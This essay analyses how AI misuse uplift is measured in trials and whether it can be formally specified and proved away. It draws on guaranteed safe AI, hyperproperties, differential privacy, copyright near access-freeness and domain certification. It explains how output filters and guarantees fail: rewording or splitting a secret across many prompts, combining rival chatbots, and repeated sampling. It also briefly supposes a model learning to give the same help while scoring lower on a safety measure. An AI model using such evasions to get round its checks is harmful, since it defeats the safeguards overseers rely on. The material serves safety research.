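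One reason to study experts is that few novices finished the laboratory tasks. People with training start closer to success, and Hong and colleagues suggest that they can also use a model better because they can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why trained researchers have reported good results from working with AI. In his post for METR, Righetti calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, since the laboratory trial directly addressed only one threat. He expects such studies to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success in novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

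The answer depends on both the uplift and how many people of each kind would make an attempt, so a large group with a tiny chance of success can matter as much as a small group with a good one. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% among 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 30% among 20 experts. AI adds two successes in each group, although the success rate triples for the novices and rises by only half for the experts.

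Neither trial measured uplift for experts. The experts in the computer study worked without AI, and the laboratory trial included no experts. "Novice" also covers a wide range of people. Half of the laboratory participants came from biological fields, although most had very little laboratory experience.

### Is uplift too ill-defined for one yes-or-no test?

A December 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, led its researchers to reject the idea of a single test for uplift. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Each person could try twice, and an expert gave some help to anyone who got stuck. The size of the uplift depended on what counted as success:

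| Definition of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference is 40 percentage points under the first definition and 20 under the other two. With so few people, even the largest difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26 in a one-sided test).

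A larger sample would not settle which definition to use. The pilot's researchers argue that the choice depends on the threat. For a lone attacker who wants to cause a disturbance, the right outcome to measure may be whether they complete the procedure at all, but for someone who needs a certain amount of a toxin, the quantity matters. The researchers also think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense, so they would rather record successes and mistakes at every stage and watch how people use the AI. In early sessions, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

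The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports part of this argument. Its yes-or-no outcome depended on nine people, while the steps, notebooks and transcripts showed much more clearly where the models helped and where they misled people. But developers have to make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards, and fixing a main outcome in advance keeps researchers from picking a favorable measure afterwards. Hong and colleagues fixed a main outcome and also reported the smaller steps, which seems better than doing only one.

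The pilot's researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves no room for uplift. The core sequence in the 2025 trial met this condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. A useful task must also be feasible with AI, and researchers may not know whether a task meets both conditions until they have run the trial.

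Trials like these are too slow to run for every new model. According to METR, the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four frontier models while it ran. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores predict what people can do. The Los Alamos researchers suggest finding the points in a task where AI makes a difference and turning them into benchmarks for later models. The transcript analysis is an early example of this, because it identified a decision that success depended on and compared newer models with older ones.

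### The five questions for both trials

The two trials differ most in their units and outcomes. In the computer study, ten people gave a large share of the answers, whereas each person in the laboratory trial contributed one result to the main comparison.

| Question | "AI raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold" | "AI did not significantly raise completion of the core tasks" |
|---|---|---|
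| What is the unit? | One person's answer to one task | One person over eight weeks |
| What is the baseline? | The internet without AI | The internet without AI or help from other people |
| What outcome is recorded? | Whether the answer was correct, or a score for a longer task | Whether all three core tasks met set standards |
| Over whom or what does the claim range? | The average over novices and eight benchmarks, with a changing choice of models | The average over novices in one laboratory, with mid-2025 models without safety classifiers |
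| What error is allowed? | A 95% confidence interval around the estimate | A 5% chance of a false alarm, and a planned 10% chance of missing a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% |

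## Writing "no uplift" as a formal specification

To prove that no output of a model helps people do X, we first have to define "helps" as a condition that a prompt and an output either meet or fail. This was easy for the cloning task in the 2025 laboratory trial because the task had a known answer, but help in general has no known answer to check against. There are several ways to write the condition, but versions closer to what people mean by uplift require a checker to know more about the user and the world.

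A lock with a six-digit code shows the differences. The owner picked one of the 1,000,000 possible codes at random, and each user gets a single guess, so someone with no information has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of opening the lock. A chatbot knows the code, and the specification should stop it from helping users open the lock. Suppose the owner will tolerate a rise of at most ε (epsilon) in a user's chance of success, and sets ε at 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

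### Four candidate specifications

Let p(u) be the probability that user u succeeds without the chatbot, and p(u,o) the probability that u succeeds after receiving the output o. These are the probabilities that S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 1, respectively, for user u.

| Specification | Condition | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed list | o contains nothing on a list L | The text and the list |
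| 2. One user | p(u,o) − p(u) ≤ ε for a given user u | What u knows, what u can do, and how the lock works |
| 3. Class of users | p(u,o) − p(u) ≤ ε for every user u in a class C | The same for everyone in C |
| 4. Sequence of outputs | p(u,o₁,…,oₙ) − p(u) ≤ ε for every user in C and every sequence of outputs that user could obtain | The same, plus everything the user has already received |

A program can check outputs against the fixed list, and a filter can enforce it, without knowing anything about the reader. If the code is 482913 and the list contains it, the filter blocks every output with those digits in that order. But the chatbot can still write the code in words, give one digit per answer, or reply "Yes" when a user asks whether the code is 482913. The filter also blocks the code when the owner has taped it to the door, even though repeating it then helps nobody. Adding entries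 to the list would catch some of the outputs the filter misses, but no list of words can account for whether the code is already posted on the door.

The one-user specification instead measures how much the output raises the user's chance of success. Revealing the first digit leaves 100,000 possible codes, so the user's chance rises from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The output passes because the rise, 0.000009, is just under ε. An output that repeats the code from the note on the door also passes, as it should, because a user who can read the note was already certain to succeed.

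That result holds only for the given user. The same digit would take someone who knows the other five from a 1 in 10 chance to certainty. It would do the same for someone who knows no digits but can make 100,000 guesses.

The class specification applies the limit to all such people, so somebody has to decide who belongs to the class. If the class includes people who know five digits, the chatbot can't reveal a digit to anybody, because it can't tell which user it is talking to. If the class includes every imaginable person, almost no informative answer meets the limit. Suppose another owner uses a composer's date of birth as the code, and one user knows this but not the date. An encyclopedia entry on the composer would let that user open the lock. The class has to leave some people out, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

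Outputs can also add up. Suppose the chatbot gives six answers, each revealing one digit. If a checker measures each answer separately against a user who starts with no information, every answer raises the chance by 0.000009 and passes. Together, the six answers open the lock. The effect of each answer depends on what the user already has:

| Digits already known | Chance before the next digit | Chance after it | Rise |
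|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last digit raises the chance by 100,000 times as much as the first.

The chatbot could keep a record of what it has told each user and measure how much each new answer would raise the user's current chance. It would then refuse to give a second digit, because that would raise the chance by 0.00009. But it could still give smaller hints. If it ruled out wrong codes one at a time, no answer would break the limit until only 316 codes remained. The user's chance would then be about 0.3%, more than 300 times ε. This would take almost a million answers, but a few hundred well-chosen hints would achieve the same.

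The sequence specification closes this gap by limiting the total rise in the user's chance of success from its starting point. If ε is 0.00001, a user with one guess can learn one digit but no more.

It still leaves open whose outputs count. Six people could each ask for a different digit and share the answers, so the record would have to cover groups of users who might cooperate. Two chatbots from different companies could each reveal a different three digits. Either one alone would raise the chance of guessing the code to 1 in 1,000, which meets a limit of ε = 0.001, but someone who used both would have the whole code. A developer may be able to prove something about its own model's outputs, but it can't control what the same person has gotten from a rival's model.

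### Hyperproperties

The sentence "the first digit is 4" is true of about one lock in ten. It helps a user open one of those locks, but a user who relies on it at any other lock will fail. A checker with access to only the prompt and the output cannot distinguish these cases.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why some requirements cannot apply to one run of a system at a time. A trace is the record of a single run, and a trace property is a set of permitted traces. A system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. For example, a rule might forbid a program from writing to the network after it has read a file. One trace in which this happens is enough to prove a violation. The fixed list works the same way, because the log of one conversation can be enough to prove that the chatbot broke the rule.

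A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of noninterference, a security policy under which the commands of users with secret clearance must not affect what other users see. A single trace is not enough to check this policy, because the check also depends on what the other users would have seen without the secret commands. A limit on mean response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

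Specifications 2 to 4 have features of both examples. Suppose the chatbot, the user and the lock form a single system, and each trace records the answers, the guess and whether the lock opened. A single trace in which the user learns a digit and opens the lock doesn't show uplift, since the user might have guessed the code anyway. Showing uplift requires comparing runs like this with runs in which the user received nothing. If ε is zero, deleting the chatbot's answers must not change the chance of opening the lock, which closely resembles noninterference. A positive ε limits how often something happens across many runs, as the response-time rule does. The average effect in an uplift trial is also a fact about many runs.

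The difference matters for filters because removing some of a system's possible behaviors never breaks a trace property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could have done, but it reveals the secret.

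The same thing can happen with the lock. A chatbot that names a random first digit provides no uplift, because it is right one time in ten, the same as a guess. If a developer adds a filter that removes false statements, only the correct digit gets through, and the user's chance of opening the lock rises tenfold even though the filter added no new output. But with a fixed list, removing outputs can never cause a violation.

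Clarkson and Schneider give a method for verifying one class of hyperproperties, but they had no complete method for the rest. In ordinary software, engineers can analyze the code behind both of the runs they compare, but in a test of uplift both runs include a person and a physical task. The checker therefore needs a model of the user, the baseline and the relevant part of the world.

Given such a model M, a program could in principle calculate the rise for each output. "The rise is at most ε according to M" would then be a condition on x and o, like any other output property. A proof could show that every output meets this condition, but if M is wrong about people or locks, the real rise may exceed ε even though the proof is valid.

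### The choice of comparison

Specifications 2 to 4 all subtract the chance of success without the output, so they need a definition of "without". Richens, Beard and Thompson dealt with the same problem when they defined harm mathematically in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

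| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Average effect, compared with no treatment | +30 points | +30 points |
| Patients who survive because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues measure the harm of an action against a default action, and count only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default. By this measure, Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and Treatment 1 harms nobody, although a trial would find the same average effect for both. As in the exam example, success rates alone can't separate the people helped from the people harmed; that requires a causal model of how the treatment works.

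Misuse differs from medicine because an output that benefits the user harms somebody else. A strict specification would limit the probability that an output turns a user's failure into success, so that users whom the chatbot misleads could not cancel out those it helps. When success is very rare, this differs little from limiting the rise in the probability of success. If the chatbot reveals the first digit of the lock, the probability of turning failure into success is between 0.000009 and 0.00001, and the probability of success rises by 0.000009.

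The choice of default matters much more. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision. For a chatbot, the default could be a refusal, a web search, an older model or a rival's model. Because similar material was online, RAND classified no output in its 2024 trial as harmful, which in effect made the internet the default.

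If a rival's chatbot would have revealed the same digit, the rise is zero and the output passes. Suppose two chatbots both reveal the entire code, and each developer uses the other's as its default. Each developer can correctly claim that its own chatbot made no difference, even though users of either can open the lock. Richens and colleagues note that the awkward cases for such definitions also arise in the study of causation, and they think a formal causal analysis can resolve them. But an analyst would still have to choose a default.

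*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, which judges an outcome against a default level of well-being. Under this definition too, whether an outcome counts as harm depends on the default. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for example in euthanasia cases, and so about whether anyone was harmed. A proof of "no uplift" would be open to the same disagreement, because whoever writes the specification must choose the comparison before proving anything.

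### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A research program called guaranteed safe AI aims to build models like M and prove things about them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

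Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier needs a world model to check the relation between inputs and outcomes, and that without one it can check only the relation between inputs and outputs. The fixed list concerns outputs, and the other three candidates concern outcomes. The framework also allows specifications that contain counterfactual questions or hyperproperties, so in principle it could express all four.

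Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proof mainly because testing leaves too much out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare current AI testing to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but AI systems, unlike bridges, also have to withstand users who deliberately look for their weaknesses.

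A world model of misuse has to include people, whom nobody can predict precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every behavior in the set. This is the reasoning behind the class specification, and it works well for the lock. A user who has learned one digit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, whatever code they try. We can prove this without predicting the guess, because the owner chose the code at random and the lock allows only one attempt.

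There is no such simple limit on what a person can do in a laboratory. Even the researchers who ran the eight-week trial in 2025 greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, though they only had to estimate an average for supervised people with known materials. A world model for "no uplift" would need far more accurate estimates for unsupervised people.

Errors in the world model also limit what a proof can establish. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model has a small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is 0.1% and the proof covers 1,000 steps, the probability that the guarantee holds in the real world may be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A developer that is only 99% sure of its model of the user can't support a limit of 0.00001 on the rise, because its 1% doubt is 1,000 times larger than that limit.

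Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are harder to write for general-purpose systems. One of their examples is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

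The developer could also use a surrogate, such as an expert's score for a plan. But a surrogate can fail when a system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A model trained to keep its answers below a certain score might learn to give the same help in a form that scores lower.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI dangerous enough to escape human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would suggest that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That argument is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who succeeds one time in a hundred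 may be dangerous even without an accurate world model.

### The claim that proof can eliminate misuse

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further, arguing that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. They propose that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof of its own safety. They say such a system could "eliminate misuse", because no user, however malicious, can persuade an AI to do something it provably cannot do.

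A proof covers only what the specification rules out. A chatbot that provably never prints the code 482913 could still write it in words. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never invents bioweapons must impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it. Somebody would first have to turn the requirement into mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the problem of specifying complex requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct", and recommend starting by proving easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

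They also want checks outside the AI. In their example of a bioterrorist attack, every stage would require proofs of safety, from the software that designs molecules to the machines that make DNA and the drones that deliver a weapon. Several independent barriers would be safer than a chatbot filter alone, but each needs its own specification, and some specifications would not stop a well-informed attacker. One of their examples of provably compliant hardware is a lock that opens only with the correct key. A code lock that met this specification would still open for a thief who had learned the code from a chatbot.

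Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these verified systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks like today's language models, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code with a proof attached. Even if this succeeds, the guarantees will apply to the new code, not to the models that people used in the uplift trials.

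### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the worst dangers of AI arise in the physical world. In his example, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not cause a failure. That guarantee didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

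Dickson thinks chatbots are harder still. To prove that a reply won't mislead anyone, a modeler would have to know where it will end up. The user might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind to model. "No uplift" raises the same problem, since the person who asks for a digit may not be the person at the lock. Dickson adds that a member of the public who receives a proof about an online chatbot can't confirm that the proof describes the system they're using.

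He also thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating an entire human body for years. By 2022, researchers had simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that this overstates the proposal's difficulty, because its supporters wanted to answer narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds shares Dickson's doubts, and says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

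In a comment on a 2025 post about the debate, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had meant a list of permitted sequences, not an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Experts, for instance on a biosafety board, would draw up the list, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This reverses the fixed list, which names what is forbidden. It is much more practical than an automatic test, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the human body. It suits a machine whose customers can wait for approval of a new sequence, but a chatbot restricted in this way could give only answers that somebody had already approved.

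Dickson wrote that supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to prove failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification itself may refer to probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Specifications 2 to 4 already allow for this by including ε. But proving that a probability is at most ε still requires a sound model of the user, so this answers Dickson's point about certainty but not his point about modelling.

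Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees doesn't forecast it precisely, but it may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Similarly, to show that a virus can't infect people, researchers might need to rule out only one step that infection requires. She concedes that this test would also reject some helpful therapies. The test would cover only infection, and Dickson had noted that a DNA sequence could do damage in other ways.

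Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields that are scientifically well understood, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. A guarantee that no output of a language model provides uplift would have to cover both natural language and what individual people do with it, so by her account it is outside the approach's scope.

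In the comments below her post, one reader asked how anybody could build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested limiting how much information an AI may send to people, since a short enough message might be safe whatever it contains. This works for the lock, and it requires no model of the user's psychology. A message of N yes-or-no answers can multiply a user's chance of guessing the code by at most 2^N, so three answers would raise the chance from 1 to at most 8 in 1,000,000, a rise below ε. Ordinary chatbots send far more information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any six-digit code, and a single reply of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry as much information as about 1,500 such answers.

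Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's reply. He complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. He likes the idea of monitoring AI systems while they run, as Ammann does, but he wrote that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee depends on its assumptions, and a monitor can detect when they fail. A lock can count guesses and shut down after the first, but if someone is working on a weapon in a private workshop, a chatbot's developer can usually monitor only the conversation.

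He also called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects already had funding.

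## Guarantees about outputs that have been proved

Researchers have proved some limits on language model outputs using proofs that require no model of the reader. The proofs bound how far a system's outputs can depart from a reference that a computer can evaluate, such as a second model that was not trained on a certain book. No such proof exists for the classifiers that companies use to filter outputs.

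### Differential privacy

Several of these proofs draw on differential privacy, a guarantee from 2006. Organizations that published data about people used to rely on removing names and other identifiers to protect privacy. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this failed because an unusual combination of details could still identify someone, especially alongside outside information. Differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

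Suppose a survey asks students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each student tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A student who has cheated says yes 75% of the time, and one who hasn't does so 25% of the time, so either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of student as from the other. Nobody can be sure from a yes that the student cheated, but the researchers can still estimate how common cheating is.

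In general, a procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one entry in its data multiplies or divides the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The survey's factor of 3 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. When the procedure trains a language model, the result is the model, so inspecting the model reveals little about whether a particular document was in its training data. The definition compares two probabilities, as a specification of uplift does, but here a computer can run the procedure on both versions of the data.

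The limit weakens with repetition. If a student answers the survey question twice, with new coin tosses, the pair of answers can be 9 times as likely from one kind of student as from the other. After ten answers, the factor can reach about 59,000. The way guarantees combine over repeated use is called composition.

### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) makes a similar comparison for copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Accidental similarity is allowed, so if two poets independently write the same poem, both poems are original. Vyas and colleagues therefore ask how much more likely a model is to produce a text because it had access to a protected work.

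For each protected work C, the definition needs a "safe" model that never saw C during training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output o and every protected work C,

p(o|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(o|x),

where p(o|x) is the probability that the model writes o in reply to x. The number k is measured in bits. If k is 0, no output is more probable than under the safe model. If k is 1, an output can be twice as probable, and if k is 10, it can be 1,024 times as probable.

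The same limit applies to any set of outputs, because we can add up the inequality over everything in the set. If the safe model has a 2^−100 chance of writing something similar to C by accident, a model with k = 10 has at most a 2^−90 chance. The proof works for every set, so it doesn't require a definition of "similar". If a user pastes in a protected text and asks the model to repeat it, the output passes, because the safe model would repeat the text too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where the software isn't to blame for the copy.

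Vyas and colleagues avoid training a separate safe model for every protected work, which would be far too expensive. They split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. For any given work, at least one model was trained without it. They then combine the models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and scaling the results up so that they add to 1.

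In one of their examples, each model reproduces a protected work from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected work 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected work 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never reproduces either work, even though both original models often do. Before scaling, it gives each output the smaller of that output's probabilities under the two models. Scaling divides these smaller probabilities by their sum, Z. Each output is then at most 1/Z times as probable as under the model that never saw the work, so k is log₂(1/Z). In the example, Z is 0.5 and k is 1. The more the two models agree, the closer k gets to 0.

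Calculating Z for whole texts or images is difficult, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a rejection step. A model trained on all the data generates an output, and the system releases it only if its probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of the half-data models. Otherwise the model generates another. If the system accepts a fraction ν of the outputs, the guarantee becomes k + log₂(1/ν), so rejecting half of them adds one bit to the guarantee.

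They tested this step on a small image generator, after adding copies of two pictures until the copies made up about 2% of its training data. With k set at 500, the system rejected 3.5% of the proposals, and none of 2,000 sampled images reproduced either picture. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model that had never seen a picture would produce it exactly with a probability of only about 2^−7,680. The guarantee allows that probability to grow by a factor of at most 2^500, so by their estimate the chance of an exact copy stays below 2^−7,000. They give no estimate for recognizable imitations, which are far more numerous than exact copies.

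For text, they combined two 350-million-parameter language models, each trained on half of a large collection of web pages. The average k was 0.228 bits per token, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than the originals. The bits add up over a text, so at this average rate the combined model could make a 100-token passage about 7 million times as probable as a safe model would. A typical passage of that length would have a probability of around 2^−320 under the safe model, so the chance of copying it would still be tiny. But the average comes from ordinary text, and k could be much larger for a prompt chosen to defeat the protection.

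The combined model lost little usefulness in these tests because the two models learned much the same things from their halves of the data. It suppresses whatever only one of them learned, including harmless facts. If the two models have no outputs in common for a prompt, the method cannot produce an answer.

Near access-freeness is also weaker than differential privacy because it applies only to outputs. The model's weights could still contain a complete copy of every protected work. A single leaked bit can seriously breach privacy by revealing whether somebody has a disease, but a few leaked bits are rarely enough to infringe copyright.

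### Objections to near access-freeness

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that the combined model can still reproduce its training data word for word. In Cohen's construction, the underlying training method stores every work and returns a work when a user describes its ideas. A request for rhyming advice about getting on in life might then produce the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*.

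The scaling step can cause this. Suppose one half-data model has memorized the book and returns it with certainty for this prompt, while the other was not trained on it and gives it a tiny probability, say 10^−50. The smaller of the two probabilities is then 10^−50 for the book and zero for every other output. Scaling turns 10^−50 into 1, so the combined model always prints the book.

The theorem still holds, but for this prompt Z is 10^−50 and k is about 166, which is too large to protect a text whose probability was 2^−166. The method gives a k for each prompt but does not guarantee that k is small. A developer would therefore need to withhold the answer whenever k is too large, which would make the model less useful.

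Other critics question the comparison itself. According to Cohen, the sharpest legal objection comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that someone who copies a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The same problem arises with misuse when a developer excuses an output because a rival's chatbot would have provided it. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that such guarantees are both too strict and too lenient for copyright, since the law leaves ideas free for everyone to use and sometimes encourages the use of protected expression.

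### Twenty outputs at one bit each

Even a small k for every prompt doesn't protect against many prompts. The probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. If every part can be 2^k times as probable as under the safe model, a sequence of n outputs can be 2^(nk) times as probable:

| Number of outputs | Largest factor if k = 1 | Largest factor if k = 0.1 |
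|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 4 |
| 200 | About 10^60 | About 1 million |

At one bit per output, twenty outputs are enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance, such as guessing a six-digit code, into near certainty. Reducing k to 0.1 raises the number of outputs needed to 200, which a determined user could collect in an afternoon.

How much this matters depends on whether a single output can do the harm. Suppose the safe model writes a harmful text in reply to any one prompt with probability at most s. With k = 1, the probability is at most 2s for each attempt, and at most 40s that twenty attempts produce the text at least once. The factor of a million applies when the harm comes from combining outputs, such as when each reveals part of a secret.

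Cohen proves that this weakness is real and not just the result of a loose bound. For any k above zero, there is a near access-free model from which a user can reconstruct the entire training set. Suppose k is 0.01 and the safe model answers every question by tossing a fair coin. The real model can then answer correctly 50.35% of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the majority of about 110,000 answers to the same question is correct with 99% confidence. *VA3* (2023) reports experiments in which repeated sampling made a protected image generator very likely to produce a copy, although Cohen notes that the protection tested differs from the original.

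Cohen's alternative definition is based on whether a user ends up with a copy, taking into account everything they do with the model, including follow-up prompts, and what they already know. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, for every user whose probability of copying a work is at most β with a model that never had access to it, the probability of copying is at most κ with the real model. Since the condition covers the whole interaction, splitting a request into many prompts can't get around it.

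Cohen also proves that differential privacy provides this protection if no protected expression appears in more than one item of the training data. In that case κ is about e^ε × β × N, where N is the number of protected works to which the data gives access. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, β is multiplied by about 30 million, so a user who will accept a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, which doesn't match the formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee would be of little practical use in this case.

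This definition is structured much like an uplift trial, because it compares the results the same person gets using two different models. But it protects people who are trying not to copy, and Cohen accepts that malicious users can always copy. A guarantee against misuse would have to hold for malicious users.

### Domain certification

Copyright law provides a list of protected works, but the owner of a specialized chatbot usually wants to rule out everything outside one subject. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health service whose chatbot should answer medical questions and never help with tax fraud, whatever the user types.

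A model is ε-certified for an output o if it produces o with probability at most ε for every possible prompt. A domain certificate applies the same bound to each output in a forbidden set. Both bounds cover all prompts, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The method, which they call VALID, uses two models. A large language model L proposes answers. A much smaller guide model, G, learns only from text within the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt. The system accepts a proposed answer o only if

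log₂(L(o|x) / G(o)) ≤ kN,

where N is the number of tokens in o and k is a limit per token. Otherwise the system asks L for another proposal, and after T failures it declines to answer. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x, the probability of the system producing o is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(o).

In a single attempt, the system produces o only if L proposes it and the test accepts it. The test accepts o only when L(o|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(o), so the chance of producing o in that attempt is also at most 2^(kN) × G(o). With T attempts, the chance is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(o). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no choice of prompt can break it.

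For example, an answer might have 20 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1. If the answer is about medicine, the guide might give each token a probability of 1 in 16 on average. The formula then gives a limit of 2^100 × 2^−80, or about a million, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. If the answer is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token a probability of 1 in 1,024 on average. The limit is then 2^100 × 2^−200, which is less than 1 in 10^30.

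Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the forbidden test texts had a limit below 10^−10 in all three subjects. For the medical chatbot, they also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research:

| Highest certified probability of any forbidden test text | PubMedQA score |
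|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

They suggest that a company handling ten requests a second might need a limit of about 10^−9 if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That limit is close to the stricter certificate, which lowers the chatbot's score by more than a third. The guide model can't replace the large model because it is much worse at answering questions.

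The certificate covers each text separately, but the suggested limit also treats it as covering all forbidden answers together. If there are a billion ways to word a harmful answer and each has a probability of at most 10^−10, the chance of getting any of them could be as high as 10%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits over all forbidden texts, because the set is too large to list and too hard to describe, so they certify the texts in a finite test set instead.

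Adding up the formula's limits over all forbidden answers wouldn't help much. For 20-token answers with k = 5, the total limit is 2^100 times the guide's chance of writing anything forbidden. Even if that chance were one in a trillion, the total limit would be far above 1, which is no restriction on a probability.

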